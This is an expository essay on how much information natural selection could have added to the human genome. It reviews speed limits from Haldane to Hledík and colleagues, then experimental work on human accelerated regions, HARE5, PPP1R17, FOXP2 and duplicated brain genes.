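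The geneticist Motoo Kimura concluded that the rest of the differences were neutral. He estimated that mammals replace a DNA letter about every two years, far faster than Haldane's limit allows. Neutral changes escape the limit because nobody has to die for lack of them. In 1961, Kimura had already converted Haldane's cost of selection into bits, measuring genetic information by how improbable the result would be without selection. Without selection, a variant with a frequency of one in 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance of spreading to everybody, so if selection makes it spread, the gain is log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits. At Haldane's limit of one such gain every 300 generations, selection adds about 0.044 bits per generation, or 11,500 bits (1.4 kilobytes) over 260,000 generations.

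Haldane's calculation assumes that each replacement needs its own deaths. The biologist George Williams gave a reason to take this seriously. Suppose 10,000 variants are spreading at once, and the average individual has the worse version at 1,000 places. If each worse version reduces offspring by one per cent and these effects multiply, an individual with the better version everywhere would need over 23,000 times as many offspring as the average, which no mammal can have.

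However, an individual with the better version at every place would never be born. If everyone has a one in ten chance of the worse version at each of 10,000 places, the number of worse versions per individual has a standard deviation of 30, and nearly everyone has between 910 and 1,090. The best of them would need only about two and a half times as many offspring as the average. Because individuals differ in many variants, one death can remove many worse versions at once. John Maynard Smith calculated that if the half of each generation with the fewest good variants dies, selection can act on at least 25,000 places at once. Nelson correctly replies that real populations have finite genomes and finite numbers of offspring, but this doesn't restore Haldane's figure of one replacement in 300 generations.

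Nelson also estimates the supply of useful mutations. If one mutation in a million is beneficial and the average benefit is 0.01 per cent, only about 100 would have spread in 500,000 generations. But the one-in-a-million figure comes from an experiment on bacteria, and the result is directly proportional to it, so a figure of one in 10,000 would give about 10,000.

### Worden's speed limit

Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), a postscript to his 1995 paper of the same name, measures the effect of selection on the phenotype instead of on DNA. The phenotype is everything observable about an organism, including its behaviour. He calculates, in bits, how strongly a population is concentrated on a few of the possible values of each trait. A population in which everyone has blue eyes has one more bit than one split evenly between blue and brown. Halving the spread of body weights, from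 10 kilograms either side of the average to 5, also adds a bit.

If each couple has N children on average and two of them survive to reproduce, selection chooses one child in N/2. Worden's limit on the information a species can gain is therefore log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four children and three bits for 16. This limit covers all parts of the body together, including the immune system and the gut. In 1995 he estimated that the rate for any single part is typically a small fraction of a bit.

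Worden applies the limit to brains. Animals have had complex brains for some 100 million generations, so at a tenth of a bit per generation, a figure he uses only for illustration, selection could have put at most ten million bits into the design of any brain. The human brain's rapid growth happened only in the last two million years. He infers that at most a few per cent of its design is new, and that we have more neural circuits than other primates but hardly any different kinds. He reaches this conclusion, which Sapolsky shares, without counting any DNA.

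His companion paper, *The evolution of language by sexual selection*, allows only a few kilobytes of new brain design since language began. Applying the illustrative rate of a tenth of a bit per generation to all 260,000 generations since the split gives a similar figure of 26,000 bits, or 3.3 kilobytes. This almost matches the forum estimate of 25,000 bits based on human accelerated regions, but only by coincidence, since both calculations rest on guessed round numbers.

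According to Tyler's *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, Worden claimed in 1995 that there had not been enough time since the human–chimpanzee split for an innate language-acquisition device to evolve. In 2022 Worden drew the milder conclusion that language must have reused abilities that primates already had.

Worden also uses the limit to argue against Berwick and Chomsky's view that the operation Merge appeared in one step. If Merge needed 24 bits of new design, he calculates, the chance that somebody in a breeding population of about 8,000 would have it by luck is one in 2,000. But that is the chance per generation, and over the 4,000 generations in 100,000 years the event would be expected about twice. De Boer and colleagues make a stronger argument against a single large mutation, because they account for how rarely mutations have large benefits and how often chance eliminates those that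 do.

### What recombination changes

When an organism makes sperm or eggs, recombination shuffles the two copies of its genome together, so each child receives a new mixture. The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that this lets a species gain information far faster than Worden's limit allows.

In MacKay's model, a genome has G sites, each with a good version and a bad one, and an individual's fitness is the number of good versions it has. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies. If each child is a copy of one parent apart from new mutations, the species gains at most about one bit per generation. With recombination, it gains on the order of √G bits per generation.

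The square root comes from the spread between individuals. Suppose each individual has a good or bad version, chosen at random, at each of a million sites. The average individual has 500,000 good versions, with a standard deviation of 500. Removing the worse half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 400. The survivors are more alike, and without recombination there would soon be little variation left to select. Recombination restores most of the spread, so each later generation still gains about 300. After 100 generations, the average individual has the good version at about 53 per cent of sites.

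Suppose every site controls a separate visible trait, like eye colour. By Worden's measure, a trait that has gone from an even split to 53–47 has gained 1 − H(0.53), or 0.0026 bits, where H is the entropy formula used earlier for substitutions. Across a million traits the gain is 2,600 bits. Each couple in the model has four children, so the speed limit would have allowed 100 bits. In the first generation the gain was less than half a bit, well within the limit. The gain grows with the square of the shift away from an even split, so the limit fails only after selection has acted in the same direction for a while.

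The limit therefore doesn't hold in MacKay's model, and Worden has to show that the model is unrealistic. His 1995 paper did consider recombination, but he concedes that its mathematics wasn't rigorous. He objects that MacKay's "good" versions are invisible to any observer, but this is not a problem if they control visible traits. His main objection is that fitness isn't additive. How a protein folds is not a sum of contributions from its letters. A chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, so fitness is at the very least a product of many terms. In a complex organ such as the brain, one type of cell has to connect to a second type and avoid a third, and the organ doesn't work if a detail is wrong.

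The objection that fitness effects multiply is weaker than it looks, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. If many variants each multiply the number of offspring by 1.01, they combine much as MacKay assumed. His model fails for designs in which no part helps until all are present, but he claimed only that fitness is roughly additive for small changes to an organism that already works. Nelson, who otherwise favors strict limits, writes that most inherited variation in mammalian fitness comes from largely independent genetic differences.

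Worden also questions how sex could speed up evolution. He imagines an innovation that needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20 per cent, built in ten steps of four bits each. Each step starts with one individual in 16 and takes 130 generations to reach half the population, so the whole innovation takes 1,300 generations, at 0.03 bits per generation. The rate is this low because the steps happen one after another, which is necessary only if each step is useless without the last. If the steps were useful separately, all ten could spread through a sexual population at once, along with parts of many other innovations.

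How much of the difference natural selection could have produced depends on the kind of change required. Small contributions can add up to lengthen the period in which the fetal brain produces neurons. A new circuit for grammar is closer to Worden's picture, unless every partial version was useful too, as Pinker and Bloom argue.

### Twenty-five megabytes

Selection also has to maintain what it has built, since copying errors keep damaging it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, estimated how much useful DNA a mammal could maintain this way. He argued that each harmful mutation eventually causes one death. A very harmful one kills its first carrier, and a slightly harmful one may spread to 10,000 people before it kills one of them. Preserving any useful letter therefore takes the same amount of selection. With an error rate of one in 100 million letters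 and about one bit of selection per generation, a species could maintain 100 million letters. At two bits each, this is 25 megabytes for everything that specifies a human.

He then wrote a program that simulated the process, and its results didn't match the argument. Another participant, Wei Dai, rewrote it and found that the amount of information a species could maintain rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. An error rate of one in 100 million would then allow far more useful DNA than the whole genome contains. Yudkowsky added a note to the post withdrawing his calculation, though he still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

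According to LessWrong's summary of the discussion, the mistake is to assume that each death removes only one harmful mutation. Even if each mutation causes one death, a death can remove more than one mutation. Suppose individuals have M harmful mutations on average, shuffled by random mating. The better and worse halves of the population then differ by about √M mutations, and removing the worse half removes roughly that many per survivor. MacKay's model has the same square root. This argument assumes that the least fit individuals always die first, but selection in nature is much less orderly.

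### How much control selection has

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, give the most general version of the limit. They begin by imagining that evolution runs many times from the same starting point, with selection and without it. If an outcome *u* has probability *ψ*(*u*) with selection and *φ*(*u*) without it, the information that selection has accumulated is

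D = Σ *ψ*(*u*) log₂ [*ψ*(*u*)/*φ*(*u*)]

If selection makes no difference to the outcomes, D is zero. If it determines which of the four letters appears at each of *n* sites, D is 2*n* bits. If it only raises the chance of the better of two versions from 1/2 to 2/3, D is 0.08 bits. The outcome can be the state of the whole population, the genome of one individual or its phenotype. D is never larger for the phenotype than for the genome, or for the genome than for the population, so an upper limit for the population applies to all three.

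The cost is a measure of how unequal individuals' prospects are. If *w* is an individual's expected number of offspring divided by the population average, the cost C is the average of *w* log₂ *w*. It is zero if everyone has the same prospects. Hledík and colleagues prove that in one generation

gain in D ≤ *k*N × C

where N is the size of the population and *k* is the number of parents that selection chooses for each child, one without sex and two with it. One way to understand the factor N is to think of each choice of a parent as a biased draw. Selection biases a single draw by C bits, and there are *k*N draws in a generation. Kimura and Worden had arrived at limits that don't grow with N.

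A population can't always use all of those draws. Suppose a new variant appears and only its carrier may reproduce. The variant spreads to everyone in a single generation, but selection has made the same choice N times. This yields one bit per unit of cost, as in the older limits. If selection instead slightly raises the variant's chance of spreading and leaves the rest to luck, the gain is tiny but the cost is even smaller, so selection yields up to N bits per unit of cost. Strong selection is wasteful because most of it goes into speeding up the variant's spread, when only the final result counts.

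Weak selection is efficient, but it does almost nothing at a single site, so it is useful only across a great many sites. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites and free recombination, where each good version multiplied the expected number of offspring by 1.01. Without selection, an individual would have about 500 good versions, with a standard deviation of 16. With selection, each site had the good version only about two-thirds of the time, or 0.088 bits per site. But the 1,000 sites together held 88 bits and put individuals about 11 standard deviations above the neutral average, which took 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. The simulation multiplied the sites' effects on fitness instead of adding them, so Worden's objection to sums doesn't apply to it.

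The results also explain Yudkowsky's figure. With his error rate, strong selection can maintain about 70 million bits per unit of cost, roughly his estimate. In a population of 10,000, weak selection with recombination could maintain about a trillion, over 100 times the capacity of the genome. Without recombination, the old limits nearly hold.

### From rates to totals

As an illustration, Hledík and colleagues use an effective population size of 10,000. This is the size of an idealised population in which chance would act as strongly as it does in the real one, and for humans it is far smaller than the number of people. With two parents per child and a cost of selection of 0.03 bits, the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations would fill a tenth of the human genome's capacity.

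| Rate | Bits per generation | Total in 260,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane's one replacement in 300 generations | 0.04 | 11,500 bits (1.4 KB) |
| Worden's illustrative rate for the brain | 0.1 | 26,000 bits (3.3 KB) |
| One bit for the whole body | 1 | 260,000 bits (32 KB) |
| Illustrative values from Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 156 million bits (20 MB) |

The cost of 0.03 is modest. By Hledík and colleagues' formula for weak selection, it corresponds to a variance in fitness of about 0.04, which means that a typical individual's fitness differs from the average by 20 per cent. Their paper gives a variance of 0.018, which would give a cost of 0.013, 260 bits per generation and a total of about 8 megabytes. The difference is small compared with the gap between either figure and the older limits.

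Twenty megabytes is about half of the 39 needed to describe every genetic change in the human lineage, and over five times the 3.7 needed for substitutions in the functional tenth of the genome. At this rate, selection could have written every functional difference several times over, so the speed limit would not rule anything out. But Hledík and colleagues think selection is unlikely to have accumulated that much information. Some selection was probably strong, and strong selection requires larger differences in reproductive success to add the same amount of information. Selection may also have changed direction and undone earlier gains. The calculation also assumes that all differences in reproductive success go toward adding new information, although some only remove harmful mutations.

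The low totals are just as weakly supported. Those based on Haldane and Worden assume that selection acts on variants more or less one at a time, and no proof of the limit of one bit per generation covers recombination. I would treat 32 kilobytes as a plausible figure for slow evolution and 20 megabytes as a true ceiling that evolution probably never approached.

### Which rate fits the brain

The efficient kind of selection requires polygenic traits, which many genetic variants each influence slightly. Genome-wide association studies look for such variants by comparing the DNA of many people to find which variants are more common in those with more of a trait. Hledík and colleagues note that these studies commonly find many variants of small effect. Brain size and cognitive test scores fit this pattern. If selection favoured larger brains or better reasoning, it would have acted weakly on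 many sites in the genome at once, as in the 1,000-site simulation.

This also casts doubt on one of the filters in the previous count. Less than 15 per cent of the human genome shows detectable selection, but Hledík and colleagues point out that the rest could still hold considerable information about polygenic traits, spread too thinly to detect at any one site. Conversely, the detectable part probably holds less than two bits per letter, because several different sequences would often work equally well.

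Growth in brain size may have needed very little information from selection. If the standard deviation of brain size is ten per cent of the average, a fourfold enlargement is a shift of 14 to 15 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. If the spread stays the same, a shift of *d* standard deviations takes *d*²/(2 ln 2) bits. That is about 88 bits for the 11 standard deviations in the simulation and about 150 bits for the brain. Selection could supply 150 bits in 4,000 generations even at Haldane's rate.

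Growth was uneven, though. *Evolving a Field* (2026) cites Philip Gingerich's analysis of skull volumes over the past two million years, which found two separate periods of strong increase. *Evolving a Field* also discusses whether the growth was too fast for standard evolutionary theory, and recommends testing this with quantitative genetics, the mathematics of traits such as skull volume.

Describing the DNA behind such a change could take far more than 150 bits. If 1,000 substitutions produced the larger brain, a list of them would need about 25,000 bits. But if many thousands of other substitutions would have done as well, chance determined which ones spread, and selection only ensured that enough of them did. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar point in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. If somebody writes a program mostly from random bits and may correct only K of them,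 far more than K bits can have a function in the finished program. A speed limit on selection therefore restricts how much of the genetic difference had to be right, but the list of changes that affect the brain can be much longer.

Studies of living people are only indirect evidence of whether selection relied on many small genetic changes or a few larger ones. A genome-wide study can detect a variant only if some people have it and others don't, so it misses every difference that separates all humans from all chimpanzees. The variants it can detect are also a biased sample. One that gave its carriers ten per cent more offspring would spread to nearly everybody in about 200 generations and become undetectable, while one with almost no effect could remain variable for tens of thousands of generations. Most variants found today would therefore have small effects even if a few large changes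 had mattered most in our ancestors. These studies do establish that brains can vary in many small ways, which gave selection plenty of variation to act on. Whether selection used that variation or relied on a few larger changes depends on what the differences that all humans share do in the developing brain.

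## Human changes in the DNA that switches genes on and off

Most of the about 22 million substitutions on the human side do nothing, and geneticists studying the effects of the others in the brain have to guess which ones to examine. King and Wilson's idea that the important changes were regulatory barely narrows the search, because more than 98 per cent of the genome does not code for protein. The human accelerated regions (HARs) behind the forum estimate of 25,000 bits are a better clue, since a sudden change in long-conserved DNA suggests a change in function.

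### How to find an accelerated region

Pollard, Salama and colleagues carried out one of the first searches in *An RNA gene expressed during cortical development evolved rapidly in humans* (2006). They first compared chimpanzee DNA with that of mice and rats, leaving out the human genome so that human changes could not influence which regions they picked. They kept every stretch of at least 100 letters where at least 96 per cent of positions matched. About 35,000 stretches showed this sign of constraint, with a median length of 140 letters.

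The researchers then lined up each region with its counterparts in humans and other vertebrates and tested for an excess of human changes. The test compares two models. In the first, the region may change faster or slower than is usual for conserved DNA, but its speed relative to other conserved DNA is the same in humans as in other species. The second adds an extra speed for the human branch. The ratio between the probabilities of the observed DNA letters under the two models measures the evidence for acceleration. Adding a speed always improves the fit a little, so the researchers simulated regions without acceleration to see how large the ratio gets by chance. They left the chimpanzee and rodent sequences out of this step because they had used them to choose the regions. At a threshold that allows about five per cent of false alarms, 49 regions remained. *Forces Shaping the Fastest Evolving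 Regions in the Human Genome* (Pollard, Salama and colleagues, 2006) analyses the 202 regions that passed a looser threshold of ten per cent.

HAR1 tops both lists. It is 118 letters long, and chimpanzees and chickens, whose lineages separated some 310 million years ago, differ at only two of them. Humans have gained 18 changes there since the split from chimpanzees, compared with an expected 0.27. If changes fell at random at the expected rate, the odds against getting 18 would be about 10^26 to one.

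HAR1 lies in two overlapping genes that produce RNA but no protein. One of them is active in the fetal cortex from the 7th to the 19th week of pregnancy, in cells that also make reelin, a protein essential for arranging the cortex in layers. Pollard and colleagues found the gene active in the same cells in macaques, so the human changes did not alter where it works, but they do seem to have altered how its RNA folds. The RNA's function was still unknown in 2023, according to *A Systematic Review of the Human Accelerated Regions in Schizophrenia*.

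### Causes other than selection

A conserved region that loses its function will also change faster, because selection no longer removes its mutations. But it can't change faster than neutral DNA. Near the ends of chromosomes, where HAR1 lies, neutral DNA has collected about 0.009 changes per letter in each lineage, so a HAR1 without a function would have about one change instead of 18. Pollard and colleagues found that the human rate exceeded the neutral rate in 201 of their 202 regions, while the chimpanzee rate exceeded it in only 33. A high local mutation rate doesn't explain the excess either, because the ten million letters around a typical HAR differ between the two species by 1.26 per cent, against 1.22 per cent elsewhere.

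Biased DNA repair is a more serious alternative to selection as an explanation for these changes. When the body makes sperm or eggs, a strand of DNA from the mother's chromosome can pair with one from the father's. If the two strands carry different letters at some position, the cell repairs the mismatch and tends to keep a G or C over an A or T. A new G or C can therefore spread through a population without benefiting the people who carry it, which looks much like selection.

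All 18 changes in HAR1 replaced an A or a T with a G or a C. The same bias appears in the surrounding 1,200 letters, where humans and chimpanzees differ at 44 positions. In 34 of these, an A or a T became a G or a C, and none changed the other way. *A Model-Based Analysis of GC-Biased Gene Conversion* found signs of biased repair in 13 of the 202 HARs, including the three that changed fastest, and in 75 of a larger set of 721. So the HARs that changed fastest are the weakest evidence for adaptation. Selection may still have contributed to the changes in HAR1, since five pairs of them fall on letters that face each other in the folded RNA, and each pair keeps the two letters matched.

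Whalen, Inoue and colleagues (2023) report in *Machine learning dissection of Human Accelerated Regions in primate neurodevelopment* that about a fifth of human accelerated regions (HARs) have patterns consistent with biased repair, and that most seem to have undergone positive selection before our ancestors separated from the Neanderthals. Later searches with more species have brought the number of known HARs to 3,171. They average 266 letters in length, with about 1.7 changes per 100 letters in humans and 0.2 in chimpanzees, according to *The role of contactin-associated protein-like 2 in neurodevelopmental disease*. A typical HAR therefore has four or five human changes, far fewer than HAR1.

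Kostka, Holloway and Pollard (2018), in *Developmental Loci Harbor Clusters of Accelerated Regions That Evolved Independently*, searched for accelerated regions in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans and gibbons and found roughly similar numbers in each. In the other apes, too, these regions tend to cluster near genes for brain development. Humans are therefore not unusual in having thousands of accelerated regions near brain genes, and any explanation of human intelligence has to rest on what particular human changes do.

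### Testing switches in embryos and in dishes

Most human accelerated regions (HARs) lie outside genes, and many seem to be enhancers. Researchers can test this by attaching a HAR to a reporter gene, which makes an easily seen product, and putting the pair into a mouse or fish embryo. The product appears in cells where the HAR switches the gene on. Whalen and Pollard (2022), in *Enhancer Function and Evolutionary Roles of Human Accelerated Regions*, counted 74 HARs tested this way. Fifty were active somewhere in the embryo, including 19 in the brain.

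Testing a switch in embryos shows where and when it works, but is slow and expensive. A massively parallel reporter assay tests thousands of sequences in one experiment. Researchers synthesise each sequence with its own barcode, a short tag of DNA letters, and use viruses to insert them into cells in a dish. A cell copies the barcode into RNA when the attached sequence is active. The number of RNA copies of a barcode, divided by the number of DNA copies in the cells, measures the switch's strength.

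Whalen and colleagues tested the human and chimpanzee versions of 714 HARs. Researchers can't take fetal brain tissue from chimpanzees, so the team grew neural progenitors, the dividing cells that give rise to neurons, from stem cells of two humans and two chimpanzees. Of the 714 HARs, 293 were active, and the two versions differed in strength in 159 of those. The human version was stronger in 70 and weaker in 89, so human evolution evidently weakened these switches at least as often as it strengthened them.

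Each version of the switch behaved almost identically in human and chimpanzee cells, so the change lies in the switch itself, and the proteins that operate it are much the same in both species. However, measurements from one of the two chimpanzee cell lines failed quality control, so the comparison between cells depends on a single chimpanzee.

The assay also offered a way to investigate why HARs changed so often. If selection had kept pushing a switch's activity in one direction, its changes should all strengthen it or all weaken it. Whalen and colleagues scored the human changes in 2,645 HARs one at a time using Sei, a neural network that predicts from a DNA sequence how active it will be in various tissues. In 43 per cent of the HARs, at least one change was predicted to raise activity and another to lower it, each by more than a common variant among living people typically does. For activity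 in the developing brain, the figure was 14 per cent. This is more than expected by chance, though the evidence is not overwhelming (p = 0.03).

Sei can't show how changes act in combination, so Whalen and colleagues built every possible intermediate between the chimpanzee and human versions of three HARs and measured them all. All three contained changes that worked against each other. In one region with three human changes, the first two weaken the switch and the third strengthens it, with a larger effect when the first is also present. The researchers suspect that a typical HAR began with a change of large effect, and that later changes moved its activity back towards the old level. The sample is small, and they chose these three regions because earlier experiments suggested that their human and chimpanzee versions differ. Still, if the pattern is common, counting the changes in a HAR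 overestimates how much its function has changed.

Laboratories agree only moderately about which HARs matter. Whalen and Pollard compared three assay studies that had 441 HARs in common. The table shows their results alongside those from embryos and from the 2023 assay.

| Test | HARs compared | Human and chimpanzee versions differed |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse or fish embryos | 27 | 9 |
| Assay in human and chimpanzee progenitors | 293 (active ones only) | 159 |
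| At least two of three assay studies | 441 | 37 |
| All three assay studies | 441 | 4 |

The three studies used different cells, different ways of delivering the DNA and different statistical thresholds, so some disagreement is unavoidable. An assay also removes a sequence from its normal surroundings, which may keep it permanently shut off, so a difference seen in a dish may not occur in a fetus. Each study tried only a few types of cell, and a HAR that was inactive in those might work in others.

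### HARE5 and the size of the cortex

Researchers have traced the effects of a few HARs from the DNA to the brain. One is HARE5, an enhancer about 1,200 letters long that raises the activity of *FZD8*, a gene for a receptor that detects growth signals between cells. HARE5 gained ten substitutions in the human lineage and six in the chimpanzee lineage, according to *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression*.

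Boyd and colleagues chose HARE5 in 2015 from nearly 2,700 human accelerated regions (HARs). The commentary *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* explains that they looked for HARs that carry the chemical marks of active enhancers in developing brain cells. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* reports that in mouse embryos, the human version of HARE5 switched on a reporter gene in the cortex earlier and more strongly than the chimpanzee version did. The team then bred mice in which either the human or the chimpanzee version controlled a copy of the mouse *Fzd8* gene. With the human version, neural progenitors divided faster and the cortex grew larger.

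In this experiment, the added DNA can land anywhere in the mouse genome, and nearby DNA may raise or lower its activity. The researchers did not control for this, so part of the difference between the two groups of mice could be due to where the added DNA landed.

Editing a genome at a chosen spot avoids this problem. In *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025) used edited mice as well as human and chimpanzee tissue. They found that the human version of HARE5 controls how much radial glia, the dividing cells of the fetal brain that produce the cortex's neurons, multiply and how readily they turn to making neurons. They found that it also affects connections in the cortex.

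Ten substitutions take at most 340 bits to describe, using the earlier figure of 34 bits each. HARE5 is good evidence that a very small genetic change can alter how a cortex grows. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence, because a larger cortex doesn't give a mouse human intelligence. The experiments also can't show how much the same changes contributed in our ancestors, whose cortex was already far larger and grew for much longer.

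### PPP1R17 and slower division

The second well-studied case, the gene *PPP1R17*, works in the opposite direction. It sits next to two HARs. In *Rewiring of human neurodevelopmental gene regulatory programs by human accelerated regions*, Girskis and colleagues (2021) compared its activity in the developing brains of several species. According to the Allen Institute's account of the work, the gene is active in different brain regions and cell types in humans than in macaques, ferrets and mice. In the developing cortex, it is active in humans but not in mice or ferrets.

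When the researchers added more of the gene's product to mouse brain cells, the cells grew and divided more slowly. This is consistent with human progenitors, which are known for dividing slowly. Christopher Walsh, who led the study, acknowledged that one might expect a big brain to need faster division, but suggested that slow division may allow cells to copy their DNA more accurately.

Both faster and slower cell division can contribute to a larger brain, because the number of rounds of division equals the time available divided by the time each round takes. A faster cycle fits more rounds into the same period. A slower cycle gives fewer rounds unless the period lengthens by a larger proportion than the cycle does, and the human cortex does produce neurons for longer than the cortex of other primates. HARE5 and *PPP1R17* may therefore have opposing effects on the number of rounds, or act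 at different stages. Sapolsky's simple instruction to divide a couple more times could be the net result of several changes, some of which would reduce the number of rounds on their own.

The evidence linking HARs to *PPP1R17* is incomplete. Girskis and colleagues slowed the cells with the gene's product rather than by swapping one version of a HAR for another, and they call *PPP1R17* only a "putative" target of HARs. *Examining the NEUROG2 lineage and associated gene expression in human cortical organoids* later added evidence for the link, using organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human stem cells. NEUROG2, a protein that switches on other genes, bound both to a HAR near *PPP1R17* and to the start of the gene, and it was enough to turn the gene on. Because the protein binds in both places, the result doesn't show how much the HAR contributes.

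Girskis and colleagues report that the pattern of activity shifted once between other mammals and primates and again between other primates and humans, so only the second shift is part of the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

### Switches that humans lost

Humans also lost stretches of DNA that chimpanzees still have. Losing an enhancer can reshape one part of the body, as with the stickleback's pelvic fins. Describing a typical deletion takes only about 30 bits, whether it removed a hundred letters or a thousand.

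Human cells no longer contain the sequences deleted during human evolution, so Fair, Pavlovic and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping cis- and trans-regulatory target genes of human-specific deletions*, studied them in chimpanzee stem cells. They targeted 6,358 deleted sequences of at least 50 letters each, 7.2 million letters in total, with a modified form of the gene-editing tool CRISPR that silences DNA without cutting it. They silenced the sequences one by one in different cells and looked for those whose silencing changed how fast the cells multiplied. Other researchers have used reporter assays to study deletions of up to 31 letters.

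This kind of screen tests a sequence in its natural place in the genome, which a reporter assay does not. But the screen used stem cells, so it would miss a sequence that matters only in the fetal cortex. Most of the deletions are probably neutral, but even if all 6,358 mattered, listing them would take only about 190,000 bits, or 24 kilobytes.

### Old genes under adjusted control

An enhancer can control a gene far away, because DNA folds and brings distant stretches into contact. The nearest gene is therefore not always the one it controls. Whalen and colleagues used contact maps to link one HAR to *ROCK2*, a gene involved in brain development. When they activated that HAR in human neurons, *ROCK2* became more active but another nearby gene, *E2F6*, did not.

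Pal, Noble and colleagues, in *Resolving the three-dimensional interactome of human accelerated regions*, mapped which genes HARs contact in human and chimpanzee neural stem cells. They found 2,963 genes that 1,590 HARs contact in both species. Some contacts occur in only one species, but those genes have no function in common and are no more likely than others to differ in activity between humans and chimpanzees. Pal and colleagues conclude that HARs influenced the brain more by changing the activity of genes they already targeted than by acquiring new targets. Many of the targets are active in outer radial glia, progenitor cells that biologists link to the expansion of the cortex.

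This is the most useful result on HARs for the argument about information, because it means that most connections between these switches and their genes were already in the ape genome. It fits the view that humans got more of what apes already had, since most adjustments to progenitors would change the number of cells. It doesn't rule out separate adaptations, because a gene that is more active in one group of neurons could also alter a particular circuit.

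### The example of *FOXP2*

*FOXP2* shows how easily a plausible genetic change can become a famous explanation for a human ability. The gene's protein switches other genes on and off, and a mutation in the gene causes difficulties with speech and language in one British family, known as KE. The review *FOXP2* gives the older view that selection probably favoured both of the amino acid changes that distinguish the human protein from the chimpanzee's. As a result, many readers came to see *FOXP2* as the language gene.

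Most of the support for this idea has weakened. In a selective sweep, a variant spreads quickly along with the DNA around it, leaving unusually little variation nearby. Early research seemed to find a recent sweep at *FOXP2*, but a 2018 reanalysis found none. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* adds that archaic humans also had both amino acid changes. Berwick and Chomsky's account requires a change that all living people share and Neanderthals lacked, so neither of these changes fits. One of the two also arose independently in some carnivores and bats, which do not speak.

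The two human amino acid changes in *FOXP2* probably have some effect. Mice that received both differed from other mice in learning and in the shape and flexibility of their neurons' connections, but these differences fall far short of grammar. The KE family shows that speech needs a working copy of *FOXP2*, just as it needs a working tongue, but this is little evidence of what changed when speech evolved.

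*Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* examined 13 common variants in 812 people and found no link with language ability. The study could not test the two famous human changes to FOXP2, because everyone has them, so its result doesn't show whether those changes affect language.

### How much of the difference these changes cover

Almost all the regulatory changes that researchers have worked out alter when, where or how strongly a gene that apes already had is active. In the brain, the best-known changes act on the cells that divide to produce neurons. Walsh told Medical Xpress in *Many of the fastest-evolving human genes linked to evolutionary changes* (2021) that human brain evolution involved "dozens or perhaps even hundreds of sites" rather than a single key gene. The assays suggest that the number is at the upper end of that range or higher.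 If the proportion Whalen and colleagues measured (159 of 714) held for all 3,171 HARs, about 700 would work differently in human neural progenitors.

Very few HARs have been tested in a living brain. Whalen and Pollard single out four that researchers have tied to a specific gene and trait. One acts in limbs, one in sweat glands and one in the testes, which leaves HARE5 as the only one that acts in the brain. More recently, *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* reports that mice without another HAR, HAR123, are less flexible in their thinking. Removing the enhancer shows that it matters in mice, but not what the human changes to it did.

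The 2,645 HARs contain about 13,000 human changes. Sei predicts that 2,121 of these affect enhancer activity in the brain more than a common variant does, and that only 61 have more effect than the average disease mutation. Listing the 2,121 by the method used earlier for substitutions takes about 50,000 bits, or six kilobytes, which is twice the forum estimate. The predictions are approximate, and some of the changes cancel each other out, so the useful information could be well below that.

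Yet the 13,000 changes are only about one in 1,700 of the substitutions on the human side, and all the known HARs together cover less than a thirtieth of one per cent of the genome. The search for HARs can find only DNA that was already conserved in other animals, so it misses the new enhancers that the constraint filter also excluded. Yoo and colleagues looked for the stretches that changed most in each lineage, whether or not they had been conserved before. They found 3,268 on the human branch, more than twice the 1,581 found in earlier, incomplete genomes. These stretches are rich in repeats, and the method doesn't correct for high mutation rates, so many may be neutral. But they also carry the chemical marks of regulatory DNA more often than expected by chance. Many lie in segmental duplications, the parts of the genome where humans also gained extra copies of whole genes.

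## Human-specific duplicated genes: SRGAP2, NOTCH2NL and ARHGAP11B

Human accelerated regions mostly adjust genes that apes already had, whereas segmental duplications gave humans a few proteins that no other living ape makes. In *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*, Real, Hebbar and colleagues (2026) count at least five families of duplicated genes that researchers have linked to the expansion of the human frontal cortex. The best studied are *SRGAP2*, *NOTCH2NL* and *ARHGAP11B*.

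### How a partial copy can interfere with the original

When a gene is duplicated, one copy can keep doing the original job while mutations alter the other without harming the organism. According to *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes* (Saccone, Brancato and colleagues, 2025), the spare copy usually takes on a new role, splits the old role with the original, or decays into a pseudogene, a remnant that no longer works.

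A duplication can also copy only part of a gene. The coding letters of a gene lie in separate stretches called exons, which the cell joins together after copying the gene into RNA. A duplication that includes only the first few exons can produce a shortened (truncated) protein. It may keep the part that attaches to other proteins but lack the part needed for the full protein's function.

A truncated copy of a gene can reduce the activity of the original. Suppose a protein works only as a pair of complete molecules. If the cell makes *r* truncated molecules for every complete one and pairs form at random, the number of working pairs falls to 1/(1 + *r*) of what it was. It falls to half when the cell makes equal amounts of both, and to a quarter when it makes three truncated molecules for each complete one. Geneticists call this interference a dominant-negative effect.

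*Sibling rivalry among paralogs promotes evolution of the human brain* (Tyler-Smith and Xue, 2012) describes how the copy of *SRGAP2* produces an incomplete protein that works against the original. Real and colleagues note that most of the human-specific genes linked to the cortex began as incomplete duplications. Some of the resulting proteins interfere with the parent protein, while *ARHGAP11B* acquired a new function.

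### SRGAP2C and slow-maturing synapses

Neurons pass signals to one another at synapses. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny knobs on the branches where a neuron receives its inputs. All mammals have the gene *SRGAP2*, and in mice its protein helps spines mature and limits their number.

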